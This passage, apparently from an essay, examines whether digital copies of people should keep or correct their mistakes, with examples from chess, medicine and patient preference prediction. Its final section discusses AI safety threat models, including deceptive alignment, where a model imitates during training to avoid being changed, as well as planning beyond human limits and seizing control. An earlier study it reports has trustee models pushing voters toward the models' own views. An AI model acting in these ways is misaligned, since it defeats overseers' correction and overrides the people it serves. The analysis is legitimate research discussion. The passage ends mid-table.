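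The answer key may treat a preference as an error. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a single best solution, the shortest route to the ball, whereas some drivers might prefer a scenic route. If the doctor's practice cases included blood pressure readings marked according to the European guideline, the model would learn to change her threshold for hypertension as well as her rule about gout. The clinic can avoid this by including only questions with an agreed answer, but it has to know in advance which ones those are.

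### Trading resemblance against value

A third approach keeps the imitation model as it is and adds an estimate of how good each action would be. Let *τ* be the imitation model's policy in a given situation and *Q*(*a*) the estimated value of action *a*. The corrected policy *π* is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

The first term is the average value of what the copy does. The second is a penalty, weighted by *λ*, for departing from the person's behaviour.

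The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives *Q*(*a*) = *λ* log(*π*\*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)) + *λ* log *Z*. Putting this into the expression above turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part doesn't depend on *π*, so the maximum is where the divergence is zero, at *π* = *π*\*. To get *π*\*, the copy multiplies each of the person's probabilities by *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)/*λ*</sup> and rescales them to sum to 1.

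Take someone who does the right thing 30 per cent of the time and makes a particular mistake the other 70 per cent. Give the right action a value of 1 and the mistake a value of 0:

| *λ* | Right action | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (exact copy) | .30 | .70 |
| 5 | .34 | .66 |
| 1 | .54 | .46 |
| 0.25 | .96 | .04 |

At *λ* = 1, for example, the right action's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and the mistake's stays at 0.7, so after rescaling, the right action's probability is 0.82/1.52, or 0.54. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 would instead reduce that probability from 0.3 to about 0.16.

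The formula has two properties that suit a personal copy. It does not change the relative probabilities of actions with equal value. If a chess player chooses one of two equally good openings four times as often as the other, the corrected copy will too. The formula also never introduces an action that the person would never take, because that action's probability starts at zero and multiplication keeps it at zero.

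The second property is also a limitation. The family doctor diagnoses gout in one in ten patients like the man with the swollen toe. With the same values and *λ* = 0.25, her corrected copy would diagnose it 86 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the person in the table. If she had never diagnosed gout in such patients, an exact copy could not be corrected. The more consistently she makes an error, the further the clinic must lower *λ*, which also gives the estimated values more influence over the rest of the copy's behaviour.

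The result therefore depends heavily on where those values come from. The copy keeps her threshold for hypertension if both thresholds are valued equally, but not if agreement with the European guideline is valued more. Hanna's rule for suppressing the copied grandmasters' bad moves has the same form, with values from Stockfish and *λ* equal to half a pawn.

### When search makes a copy more accurate

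In a board game, a program can estimate the value of a move by looking ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added this kind of search to models that imitate people playing chess and Go. The search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that have turned out well so far and moves to which the imitation model gives a high probability. A setting controls the weight of the imitation model. This kind of search approximately solves a version of the problem above in which the divergence is measured in the other direction.

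One might expect any gain in strength to cost some resemblance to people. With a suitable setting, however, search improved both. These are the percentages of human moves that the models predicted:

| Players | Imitation alone | Best setting with search | Most weight on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
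| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The programs with search also won more than 85 per cent of their games against the imitation models. Both sides sampled moves at a temperature of 1, so some of that advantage probably came from avoiding the occasional blunders that sampling allows.

Fidelity and correctness could improve together because some of the imitation model's mistakes were not the players' mistakes. As with the chess model Allie, search probably removed moves that strong players would have recognised as losing. This fits the finding that accuracy improved most for the strongest chess players. The last column shows that fidelity and correctness no longer improve together once the search puts too much weight on winning, presumably because it starts to remove mistakes that the players really make.

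The result was less striking in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances in which everyone moves at once. Jacob and colleagues used a new algorithm based on the penalty in the formula above. At one setting, it scored 1.4 times as high as the imitation model but only matched its accuracy in predicting human moves.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, varied *λ* to imitate players of different skill in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. A small *λ* represents an expert who still follows human conventions, and a large one represents a more ordinary player. Playing with a copy of itself, their model averaged 22.7 points at *λ* = 1 and 21.8 at *λ* = 10, compared with 19.7 for plain behaviour cloning.

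In all these experiments, the imitation model represented a population, such as chess players of a certain rating or Go professionals. The search made the model a better typical player and did not have to preserve anything specific to one person.

### Adding search to models of champions

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette tried this with individuals. They gave a general chess model a learned vector for each of 16 champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and then added a search of 100 simulated continuations per move. They scored the copies by how many of the champion's moves they matched, and by how far the overall distribution of their moves was from the champion's, where 0 is a perfect match:

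| Model | Moves matched | Distance from the champion |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 45.0% | .159 |
| With the champion's vector | 45.5% | .141 |
| With the vector and search | 26.3% | .101 |

Search helped on the second measure but not on the first. Sogliuzzo and colleagues think search may lead to positions more typical of the champion even when the exact move is different, but they warn that some of the improvement may come from search smoothing the distribution of moves. The second measure compares whole collections of moves, not choices in the same position, so a copy can do well on it while usually choosing different moves from the champion.

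The copies with search were .101 from their originals on average, and the two most similar champions were about as far from each other, at .101. Two parts of the same champion's games were .046 apart on average.

The fall in matched moves is also much larger than any in Jacob and colleagues' table, where even the search with the most weight on winning lowered the match rate by less than 4 points. This suggests that the problem came from how this particular search worked, not from adding search to a copy. The study did not measure playing strength, so we can't tell whether the search corrected any of the champions' mistakes.

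Amateurs would make better subjects for such a test because they make more mistakes. Researchers could add search to one amateur's personal model and check how its play changes in three sets of positions: those where the player usually finds a good move, those where the player usually blunders, and those where several moves are equally good. A successful correction would change the model's play only where the player usually blunders.

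## When a copy should depart from the person

Whether a copy should keep a person's mistakes depends on what the copy is for. Even if a search could remove an amateur's blunders without changing the rest of their play, the resulting copy would be useless to an opponent who wants to learn where the amateur goes wrong before their game next week.

People could put a copy of the family doctor to five uses. A health authority could predict her diagnoses with it. A medical school could have students practise on it. She could let it answer her email. If she were unconscious, her own doctors could ask it which treatments she would accept. And her clinic could let it diagnose patients in her place. Each use seems to call for a different treatment of her mistakes:

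| Use of the copy | Slips (clicking "goitre") | Settled errors (the uric acid rule) | Disagreements (the blood pressure threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting her | Keep, at her rate | Keep | Keep |
| Practising or teaching | Keep if learners must catch them | Keep | Keep |
| Speaking for her | Remove | Keep if the question is what she thinks, otherwise ask her | Keep |
| Deciding for her | Remove | Correct if she would | Keep |
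| Doing her work | Remove | Correct | Usually keep |

### Who bears the mistakes

In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish four roles. The *target* is the person the model copies, the *creator* builds the copy, the *operator* uses it, and the *interactor* interacts with it. One person can have several roles. A doctor who builds a copy of herself to answer her email is the target, creator and operator, and her correspondents are interactors.

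Prediction is the simplest use, because nobody receives treatment based on the copy's output and any correction makes the forecast worse. Slips matter only for forecasting how often she will make them, because the best prediction for any single file is that she will click correctly.

Someone who practises against a copy of a person most wants it to reproduce that person's mistakes, and this can hurt the person copied. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a chess player could run a superhuman engine against a copy of an opponent to find weaknesses the player would never have thought to test. A job applicant could rehearse dozens of times with a copy of the interviewer, trying a boastful manner and then a modest one. If the real interviewer is too easily impressed by confidence, applicants can learn from a faithful copy how to exploit that. People ordinarily learn such things about each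 other only by taking some risk themselves, and the copy removes the risk for one side. But the interviewer would object to strangers being able to rehearse on a copy of her at all, and asking for her consent would address that better than making the copy less accurate.

When a copy speaks for someone, removing slips is harmless, just as a secretary who corrects a typing error misleads nobody, but other improvements can mislead. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether it is deceptive to use a copy that is secretly more polite than its target, and whether that is worse than following advice on how to write politer email. One difference is that a person who takes advice still reads the message and decides to send it, so the recipient learns that the sender was willing to be that polite. If a copy sends the message without the person reading it, the person may not have been willing to be that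 polite.

Settled errors are harder to handle. Suppose a colleague emails the doctor to ask whether a normal uric acid level rules out gout. If the copy says yes, it passes on a false rule. If it says no, the colleague will think the doctor knows this and may stop checking her diagnoses. The copy should leave that message for the doctor to answer. But if a researcher asks what she believes about uric acid, the copy can answer honestly only by reporting her mistaken belief.

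Errors that a copy adds can damage the person's reputation, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that the danger may grow as copies improve. People blame the software for a poor copy's odd remarks but treat a good copy's as evidence about the person.

When the copy does the doctor's work, its mistakes affect patients, and it may see many more patients than she does. She might see three people a year with gout and normal uric acid. A copy working in a hundred clinics like hers would see about 300 and tell about 270 of them that they have a skin infection. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give a similar example of someone prone to offensive comments who runs copies of himself on several dating sites. The clinics have good reason to correct the uric acid rule but less reason to change her blood pressure threshold, which some patients may prefer. A clinic could still require the copy to follow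 a single guideline, just as it could require her to.

In some work, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as an earlier group of human judges. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely matched those of a group of students, whom few people would consider qualified to judge. A copy of a judge should drop the judge's departures from precedent if they were errors, but keep them if they came from the discretion that makes someone a good judge. The experiment cannot settle whether they were errors, because it measured how closely decisions follow the law, not how closely they should.

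### Deciding for a patient

The law already provides human stand-ins, such as someone with power of attorney, and medicine has thought hardest about how they should decide. According to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital are unable to make their own decisions when important ones arise. The usual order of guidance is as follows:

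1. Doctors follow what the patient decided in advance, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document written while the patient was still competent.
2. If there is no such decision, a *surrogate*, usually a relative, applies *substituted judgment* and chooses what the patient would have chosen.
3. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values, the surrogate follows the patient's *best interests*, meaning what would benefit the patient most.

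Substituted judgment resembles fidelity, and best interests resembles correctness. The two overlap because what benefits a patient depends partly on what the patient cares about. Often no treatment is medically best. One person would accept months of pain for a chance to live longer and another would not, and neither is mistaken. Most of what a surrogate has to get right is therefore the patient's own priorities.

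Surrogates often mispredict what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in various hypothetical situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not clearly improve their accuracy.

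Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Another review found that surrogates predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Even a perfect copy of a patient's past wishes could also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

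### The patient preference predictor

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* to help surrogates. It would use a public survey about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's wishes from the answers of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that a decision about one patient should rest on that patient's own values.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a version usually known as the P4. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about S, such as her emails,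 medical records and any answers she had given to questions about treatment. Her family and doctors could then ask it what she would want, how strongly, and how much say she would give her family.

The closest thing to a test so far came from a group that included two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports results for 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that medical records usually contain, and one on richer information about each person's preferences. The models predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

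The comparison with partners is more informative than comparing 70.6 per cent with the 68 per cent from the older review, because that review covered different questions. But the model given only demographic facts also beat the partners, so a predictor can outperform someone's husband or wife without more personal information about them.

The P4's proponents Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that critics should compare the P4 with current practice, not with certainty. Surrogates and doctors would use its predictions as advice and still make the decision. It would also help patients who have no surrogate. A relative who disagreed with a prediction would have to explain why, which might reveal that money or grief was influencing the choice.

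Earp and colleagues cite the twins that Joon Sung Park and colleagues made from two-hour interviews as evidence that such a system could be accurate, and suggest that about 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is relative to the participants' own consistency, so it is not comparable with the surrogates' 68 per cent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows that such a score can be high without any information about the individual. In its reconstruction of the first test of the Twin-2K-500 twins, the language model reached 89.0 per cent of people's own consistency, while giving everyone the average answer to each question reached 92.6 per cent.

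### When a patient's choice rests on a false belief

Suppose the man with the swollen toe later develops severe pneumonia and loses consciousness. He has often said that he would refuse a ventilator because nobody ever comes off one. A faithful copy of him would therefore refuse, even though most patients in his condition recover after a week or two on the machine.

Answering a question from the philosopher Ben Schwan, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient whose terror of needles would have made him refuse a drip. They also mention weakness of will and passing emotions. They do not list false beliefs, but their argument easily extends to them. The man who rejects the ventilator, for example, wants to live if he can recover, and he refuses only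 because he thinks recovery is impossible.

Substituted judgment also supports this conclusion. The surrogate has to ask what the man would decide now if he were able to, and in that case a doctor would be at his bedside telling him that most patients like him recover. A copy that repeats his old remark gives what he would say without that explanation. On this view, a copy that allows for the explanation is more faithful to him.

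This does not mean that a copy should correct every false belief. Some people would listen to the doctor and still refuse, because they distrust doctors or because their remark about ventilators came from a fear of being helpless. A competent patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason, and it is hard to see why he should lose that right when he becomes unconscious. If he refused because his faith forbade the use of a ventilator, no medical fact would show that he was mistaken, so the copy should refuse too.

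The predictor therefore needs evidence of why he refused and how he would have responded to the facts. His choices alone are not enough, because the same choice can result from different combinations of goals and errors.

The usual way to test predictors makes this problem worse. Earp and colleagues recommend describing scenarios to competent people and comparing their choices with the predictions. In that test, the man would say he refuses the ventilator, and a predictor that correctly predicted that he would accept it after an explanation would be marked wrong. To test what they want the P4 to do, researchers would have to explain the relevant facts first, check that people understood them, and only then record their choices.

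### Retrieving the patient's words instead

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a generated answer is the wrong thing to give a family. If the patient's messages and records contain clear evidence of what they wanted, the family can read that evidence. If they don't, the P4 will still generate an answer from what its underlying language model has learned about people in general. The original objection to predicting from demographics would then apply again, and the family could not tell that it did.

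Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support in such cases, and she often repeated this view. More recently, she told a close friend that she had doubts, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. Marchegiani expects a P4 to give more weight to the older view because it appears more often. Fine-tuning also discards the date of each remark, its audience and whether it was a joke.

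She proposes a *patient preference retriever*, which would search the same material and show the family relevant passages word for word, for and against treatment, with the date and source of each. This would be particularly useful when the patient held a false belief. If the man's family read his remark that nobody comes off a ventilator, the doctor could tell them that it is wrong, and they could discuss how he would have responded. They would not see the mistake from a prediction alone that he would refuse. Earp and colleagues reply to a similar worry that a P4 could include reasons with its predictions, for example by citing an email from 1990. But someone would have to find the email because, as Marchegiani notes, there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular document.

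Her dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. Any one of forty remarks about independence, pain and grandchildren may be weak evidence of a patient's views on tube feeding, but together they may be good evidence. Someone has to combine them, and relatives are not very good at this. Marchegiani accepts that retrieval leaves more to interpretation and exposes more private matters, since relatives might read messages about an affair. A clinic could use both systems and check the prediction against the retrieved passages.

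Funer and Hempeler raise a more basic objection, which applies however accurate the predictor is. An advance directive is a decision as well as evidence of a preference, and others respect the writer's autonomy by carrying it out. A prediction that S would refuse tube feeding is not a decision by S. Funer and Hempeler therefore want at least as much effort to go into helping people write directives as into prediction. That seems right for people who can still be asked. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and S will never be able to write one.

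### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar debate about whether elected representatives should be *delegates*, who vote as their constituents would, or *trustees*, who vote for what they themselves judge best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, arguing that a representative who gives up his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles with four language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and then had each model vote on policies for each of them. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well the person would fare after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, it did this separately for the short and the long term, and the researchers combined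 the two:

$$U(\alpha)=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

The trustee voted for whichever answer had the higher total. Suppose a "yes" scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while a "no" scores 60 and 50. The trustee votes "yes" if only the long term counts (*α* = 0) and switches to "no" once *α* rises above 0.6, on the way to counting only the short term (*α* = 1). Another version used six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

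Experts largely agree on some of the policies, such as vaccination and limits on carbon emissions. On these, trustees that gave most weight to the long term usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting emissions rose from 75 per cent among delegates to nearly 100 per cent among these trustees. When voting on behalf of the imaginary Republicans, delegates agreed with the experts 68 per cent of the time and trustees 87 per cent.

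Other policies were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. The researchers had also asked each model for its own view, without any biography, and trustees moved towards that view. For GPT-4o, agreement with its own view rose from 63 per cent as a delegate to 83 per cent as a trustee, and for Claude Sonnet from 57 to 72 per cent. Support for more immigration, which all four models favoured, rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was very uneven across voters:

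| Imaginary voters | Delegate agrees with the model's own view | Long-term trustee agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

A trustee of this kind would keep most Democrats' votes but reverse many Republicans', on questions where neither side is simply mistaken. Digital twins already tend to shift people's attitudes when asked only to imitate them, and allowing them to improve on the person seems to make the problem worse.

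The experiment cannot show that a trustee defers to experts when it should, because the models' own views already agreed with the experts on every policy with an expert consensus. When trustees moved towards the experts, they were also moving towards the model's own view. GPT-4o-mini was an exception. It agreed with the experts slightly less as a trustee, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food were unstable. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether a delegate had predicted them correctly or whether they would have been grateful for a trustee's choices.

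Fulay and colleagues connect trustees with *extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI system should follow the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think. It resembles informed-preference accounts of well-being, which say that something is good for a person if they would want it knowing the relevant facts. The man who would accept a ventilator once he heard the recovery rate is a simple case.

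The trustees in this experiment estimated how well a voter would fare, which is closer to the best interests standard than to extrapolated volition. A Republican who learned everything about immigration might still want less of it. To test extrapolated volition, researchers would need to give real voters balanced information and time for discussion, then compare the model's votes with the ones those people cast afterwards.

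### The case for correcting a copy

These cases suggest an argument for when a copy should depart from the person. It has four premises:

1. There is a standard of correctness that does not depend on the person.
2. The system meets that standard better than the person does in cases of this kind.
3. The person would endorse the change.
4. The people who rely on the copy know about the change.

The uric acid rule can meet all four conditions, but the blood pressure threshold does not meet the first, because no agreed standard shows that the doctor is wrong.

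Even when an independent standard shows that people are wrong, correcting them for their own good is paternalism. A man may be wrong about ventilators and still be entitled to decide about his own body. This objection is strong when the person being copied is also the one who lives with the result, and the best reply is to correct only factual beliefs, and only to serve aims the person already has. The objection is weak when the copy does the person's work, because the mistakes can then harm others. A doctor with a mistaken rule about gout, for example, has no right to subject her patients to it.

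A system that corrects a person may replace the person's slant with its own, as the imaginary Republicans' trustees did. Medical advice has the same problem. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared four language models on two cases drawn from real clinical notes. In a heart case, GPT-5.2's recommended treatment scored 4.0 for aggressiveness, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2.0. All four models adjusted their advice when the patient stated a preference, but a copy corrected towards "the best treatment" would still depend on which model corrected it.

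The clinic can guard against this by testing the system on old cases with confirmed diagnoses and looking only at those where the system and the doctor disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 cases, and the system gets 70 right and the doctor 20. Correcting her looks worthwhile. But if her 20 include nearly all the skin cancers, the system should not correct her diagnoses of skin cancer. No such test is possible for immigration policy, which is a good reason to let a copy act as a delegate there.

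Often the only evidence that someone would endorse a correction is another prediction, perhaps by the same system that proposes the correction. A model that rates the ventilator as the right choice may also overestimate the chance that the man would come to agree. When the person can answer, it is better to ask them. The clinic can show the doctor the crystals and see whether she drops her rule, much as the annotators in VariErr reviewed their own reasons. Patients can do something similar in advance. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for people to edit and approve while they are well, so that it records their own decision.

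It is too late to ask someone like S whether she would want her copy corrected. But leaving it uncorrected also means predicting that she would have kept her earlier views after hearing the facts. It is sensible to correct the copy only where the evidence of her aims is strong, and to tell the family how strong that evidence is.

The doctor might also keep her rule after looking at the crystals. Even then, the clinic should not let a copy tell patients with gout that they have an infection. It could correct the copy and stop presenting it as hers, or not use it. Whether she endorses the correction affects what the clinic may do in her name, but her patients are owed a correct diagnosis either way.

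When a copy of a doctor departs from her judgment, showing patients both answers is more useful than a notice that the copy "may differ from the original", which is too vague to help, or a full list of changes, which patients wouldn't read. For example, the copy could show the doctor's probable diagnosis, a skin infection, next to the system's suggestion, gout, and explain that uric acid can be normal during an attack. The patient then gets the correct diagnosis, and nobody mistakes it for the doctor's opinion. The doctor should hear of her error first, because this exposes it to her patients. Showing both answers works only when someone reads them before acting. A copy that sends email or plays a game has to choose one answer, so its operator has to decide beforehand whether it should use the person's answer or the correct one.

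## Imitating humans as a route to safe AI

The clinic has good reason to correct its copy of the family doctor, because her mistakes harm patients. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would accept mistakes like hers in exchange for safety. They worry about future systems that are far more capable than people and pursue goals in ways nobody wanted. A copy of the doctor will misdiagnose gout, but it should be no more likely than she is to lock the hospital's staff out of their computers to stop them from overruling its diagnoses.

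### No human has wiped out humanity

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from people, so an advanced imitator would very probably not cause extinction.

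Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, which learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A very competent system of that kind that plans far ahead might find that controlling people helps it secure its reward. They want regulators to restrict such systems without placing the same burden on imitators. Most current chatbots fall between the two, because developers first train them to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning.

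The argument covers extinction but not ordinary harm, since a good copy of a fraudster would commit fraud. The first premise, that nobody has gained total control over humanity, may be true only because nobody was able to. If so, history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could think a thousand times faster or work as a million copies. The second premise, that few people would accept extinction, is more useful because it concerns what people want.

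Cohen had proposed a way to use such imitators in an earlier online exchange. A household of well-adjusted people would be recorded at a computer, and a model would be trained to predict what they would type. Many fast copies of the model could then help prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI system. In a more detailed version, the real household would make a decision whenever their choice was likely to be very informative for training the model, so people would deal with unfamiliar situations themselves.

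One critic thought that someone would build a dangerous goal-pursuing system before an imitator. The critic argued that an imitator has to learn people's quirks and biases as well as their values and reasoning, while a goal-pursuing system needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires. Cohen replied that an imperfect imitator would mostly get the quirks wrong, which would be harmless, and that a system trying to overpower people would have to understand their strategic thinking anyway.

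If Cohen is right, a copy can be safe without being faithful in every respect. It could lose the doctor's rule about uric acid as long as it kept her ordinary restraint. His critics doubted that training would preserve that restraint.

### Copies that plan too well

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that human decisions come partly from planning, so a model that imitates them well will probably learn to plan. But people plan over limited periods and usually stop when a result is good enough, and the model might not learn these limits. A copy of a manager who works hard to raise this year's sales might try to raise sales forever, regardless of the consequences. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is, and notes that an imitator's mistakes may be fairly harmless.

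In Cohen and Hutter's version of this objection, "achieve the goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve the goal as a human would", so a model might learn the simpler rule. They reply that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data. Even people who try very hard, such as engineers designing ever smaller computer chips, don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed. A model could follow the human rule in most situations and the simpler rule in a few, but that would be more complicated than following the human rule alone.

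Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument" in the earlier exchange, but was not sure that it settled the matter. Cohen's reasoning applies best to an ideal predictor, which drops any explanation that the data contradict. Krueger pictured a neural network that learns to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and that might be dangerous in between. Developers can reduce this risk by isolating the model from the outside world until training is over, since behaviour cloning needs only recorded actions. They would still have to check whether the model had learned the limits by then.

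Another objection is that a model might imitate people during training only to avoid being changed, and pursue a goal of its own afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in 2019. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that it would happen in an imitator:

- The part of the model with its own goal would have to believe that its outputs will affect the world after training. Nothing in the task of predicting people requires this belief.
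- During training, this part would contribute nothing except approval of whatever the imitating part produced. Further training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful.

The first reason is weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and release such models. Cohen and Hutter concede that the second reason depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

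### When the best imitator always fails

*Against mimicry*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, raises another problem, which remains even if training works perfectly. Christiano sees the appeal of a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do", but points out that machines and people have different abilities. A machine may therefore be unable to match a person exactly, and the instruction to imitate does not specify which differences matter.

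In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only by taking ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does. Here is how often three possible robots would do the same thing as the person on a given attempt:

| Robot | Same action as the person | Blocks stacked |
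|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 100% |
| Stacks slowly half the time, otherwise fails | 2.5% | 50% |
| Always fails | 5% | 0% |

The best imitator never stacks the blocks, and cross-entropy loss gives the same result. Suppose the model assigns a tiny, fixed probability to a fast stack because the robot can hardly ever manage one. Its loss on the person's successes is then high whatever else it does. Training can reduce only the term 0.05 × (−log *f*), where *f* is the probability the model assigns to failing. This term is lowest when *f* is as close to 1 as possible.

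The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, something the person never does. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that an imitator will only do what we would do, and that we don't really want one.

Christiano's suggested remedies replace imitation with maximisation. The robot could infer what the person is trying to achieve, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and then achieve it in its own way. But it would have to separate the person's goals from their errors, which it cannot do from behaviour alone. Or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour, but training a system to earn a high score is close to what Cohen and Hutter want to avoid. Christiano recognises that maximisation has its own problems, and thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation as well.

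Cohen answered in the earlier exchange that a good predictor would learn any human behavior it is able to learn. This is more reassuring for typing than for stacking blocks, because a computer can produce any sequence of keystrokes that a person can. But it may still be unable to reproduce the thinking behind those keystrokes. The chess model Allie, for example, could not reproduce the thinking behind human moves without search.

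### Predicting a mistake and being prone to it

A copy that matches a person's behaviour may still be more capable than that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training teaches language models to predict human errors, which is different from being error-prone. He compares such a model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She can play you accurately without being as prone to them as you are, and she must know more than the mistakes show.

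Predicting text can also be much harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that has seen only the product must factor it to predict the primes. Training a model to predict human text can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it.

Chess models show that predicting many mistakes takes much less ability than this. The Maia models play at roughly amateur strength, yet they predict some of the blunders amateurs make. A network can learn that certain players often take a pawn that looks free, even if the network can't calculate why taking it loses.

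The same is true of the family doctor's settled error. The easiest way to predict her diagnosis of the man with the swollen toe is to apply her rule about uric acid. A model can do that without knowing that the rule is false, or what gout is. But to predict her slips, such as which of 500 files she will mark "goitre" by accident, a model would need to know how tired she was and where her hand was resting. Superhuman knowledge would help mainly with mistakes that current models don't predict.

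Yudkowsky is right that prediction can reward superhuman ability, but a model can predict some human errors without it. Large language models know more than many of the people they imitate, but probably not because they learned to predict any one person's errors.

This matters for safety because a model may be able to do things that the character it plays cannot. Yudkowsky has also argued that a model able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that it needs only the fairly lazy planning that people do, and that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. For example, a model might work out how a person would order computer parts so that it can predict that person's next email, but no parts arrive unless someone sends the emails. A developer who connected the model to an email account would remove that barrier, and the only protection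 left would be that the plan is only as good as a person's.

### Errors in systems built from copies

A copy of one person can do roughly what that person can do. To achieve more, researchers have suggested running many copies, and Christiano has suggested imitating a person who has help from other AI systems. With either approach, mistakes that are tolerable in one copy can add up.

Suppose a project consists of 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a copy gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent and any error ruins the project, the probability of success is

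$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

To succeed 90 per cent of the time, the copy would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time. A check that catches nine errors in ten would achieve this. But a second copy of the same person is bad at catching errors that person makes consistently, because it shares them. For example, a second copy of the family doctor would catch "goitre" but approve "skin infection".

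Repeating the whole project has the same limitation. A second attempt may succeed if the first failed because of slips, but if step 40 depends on the doctor's false rule, the project will fail however often the copies repeat it.

Voting is another way to combine copies. Suppose nine copies of one doctor answer yes-or-no questions, each copy is right 70 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If the copies err independently, the probability that at least five are right is

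$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k}\approx 0.90.$$

If all the mistakes are settled errors, the nine copies are right or wrong together, and the vote is right 70 per cent of the time. In a mixed case, the doctor is always wrong on 15 per cent of questions and makes random slips on the rest, with the same overall accuracy:

| The doctor's mistakes | One copy | Nine copies | A very large number of copies |
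|---|---|---|---|
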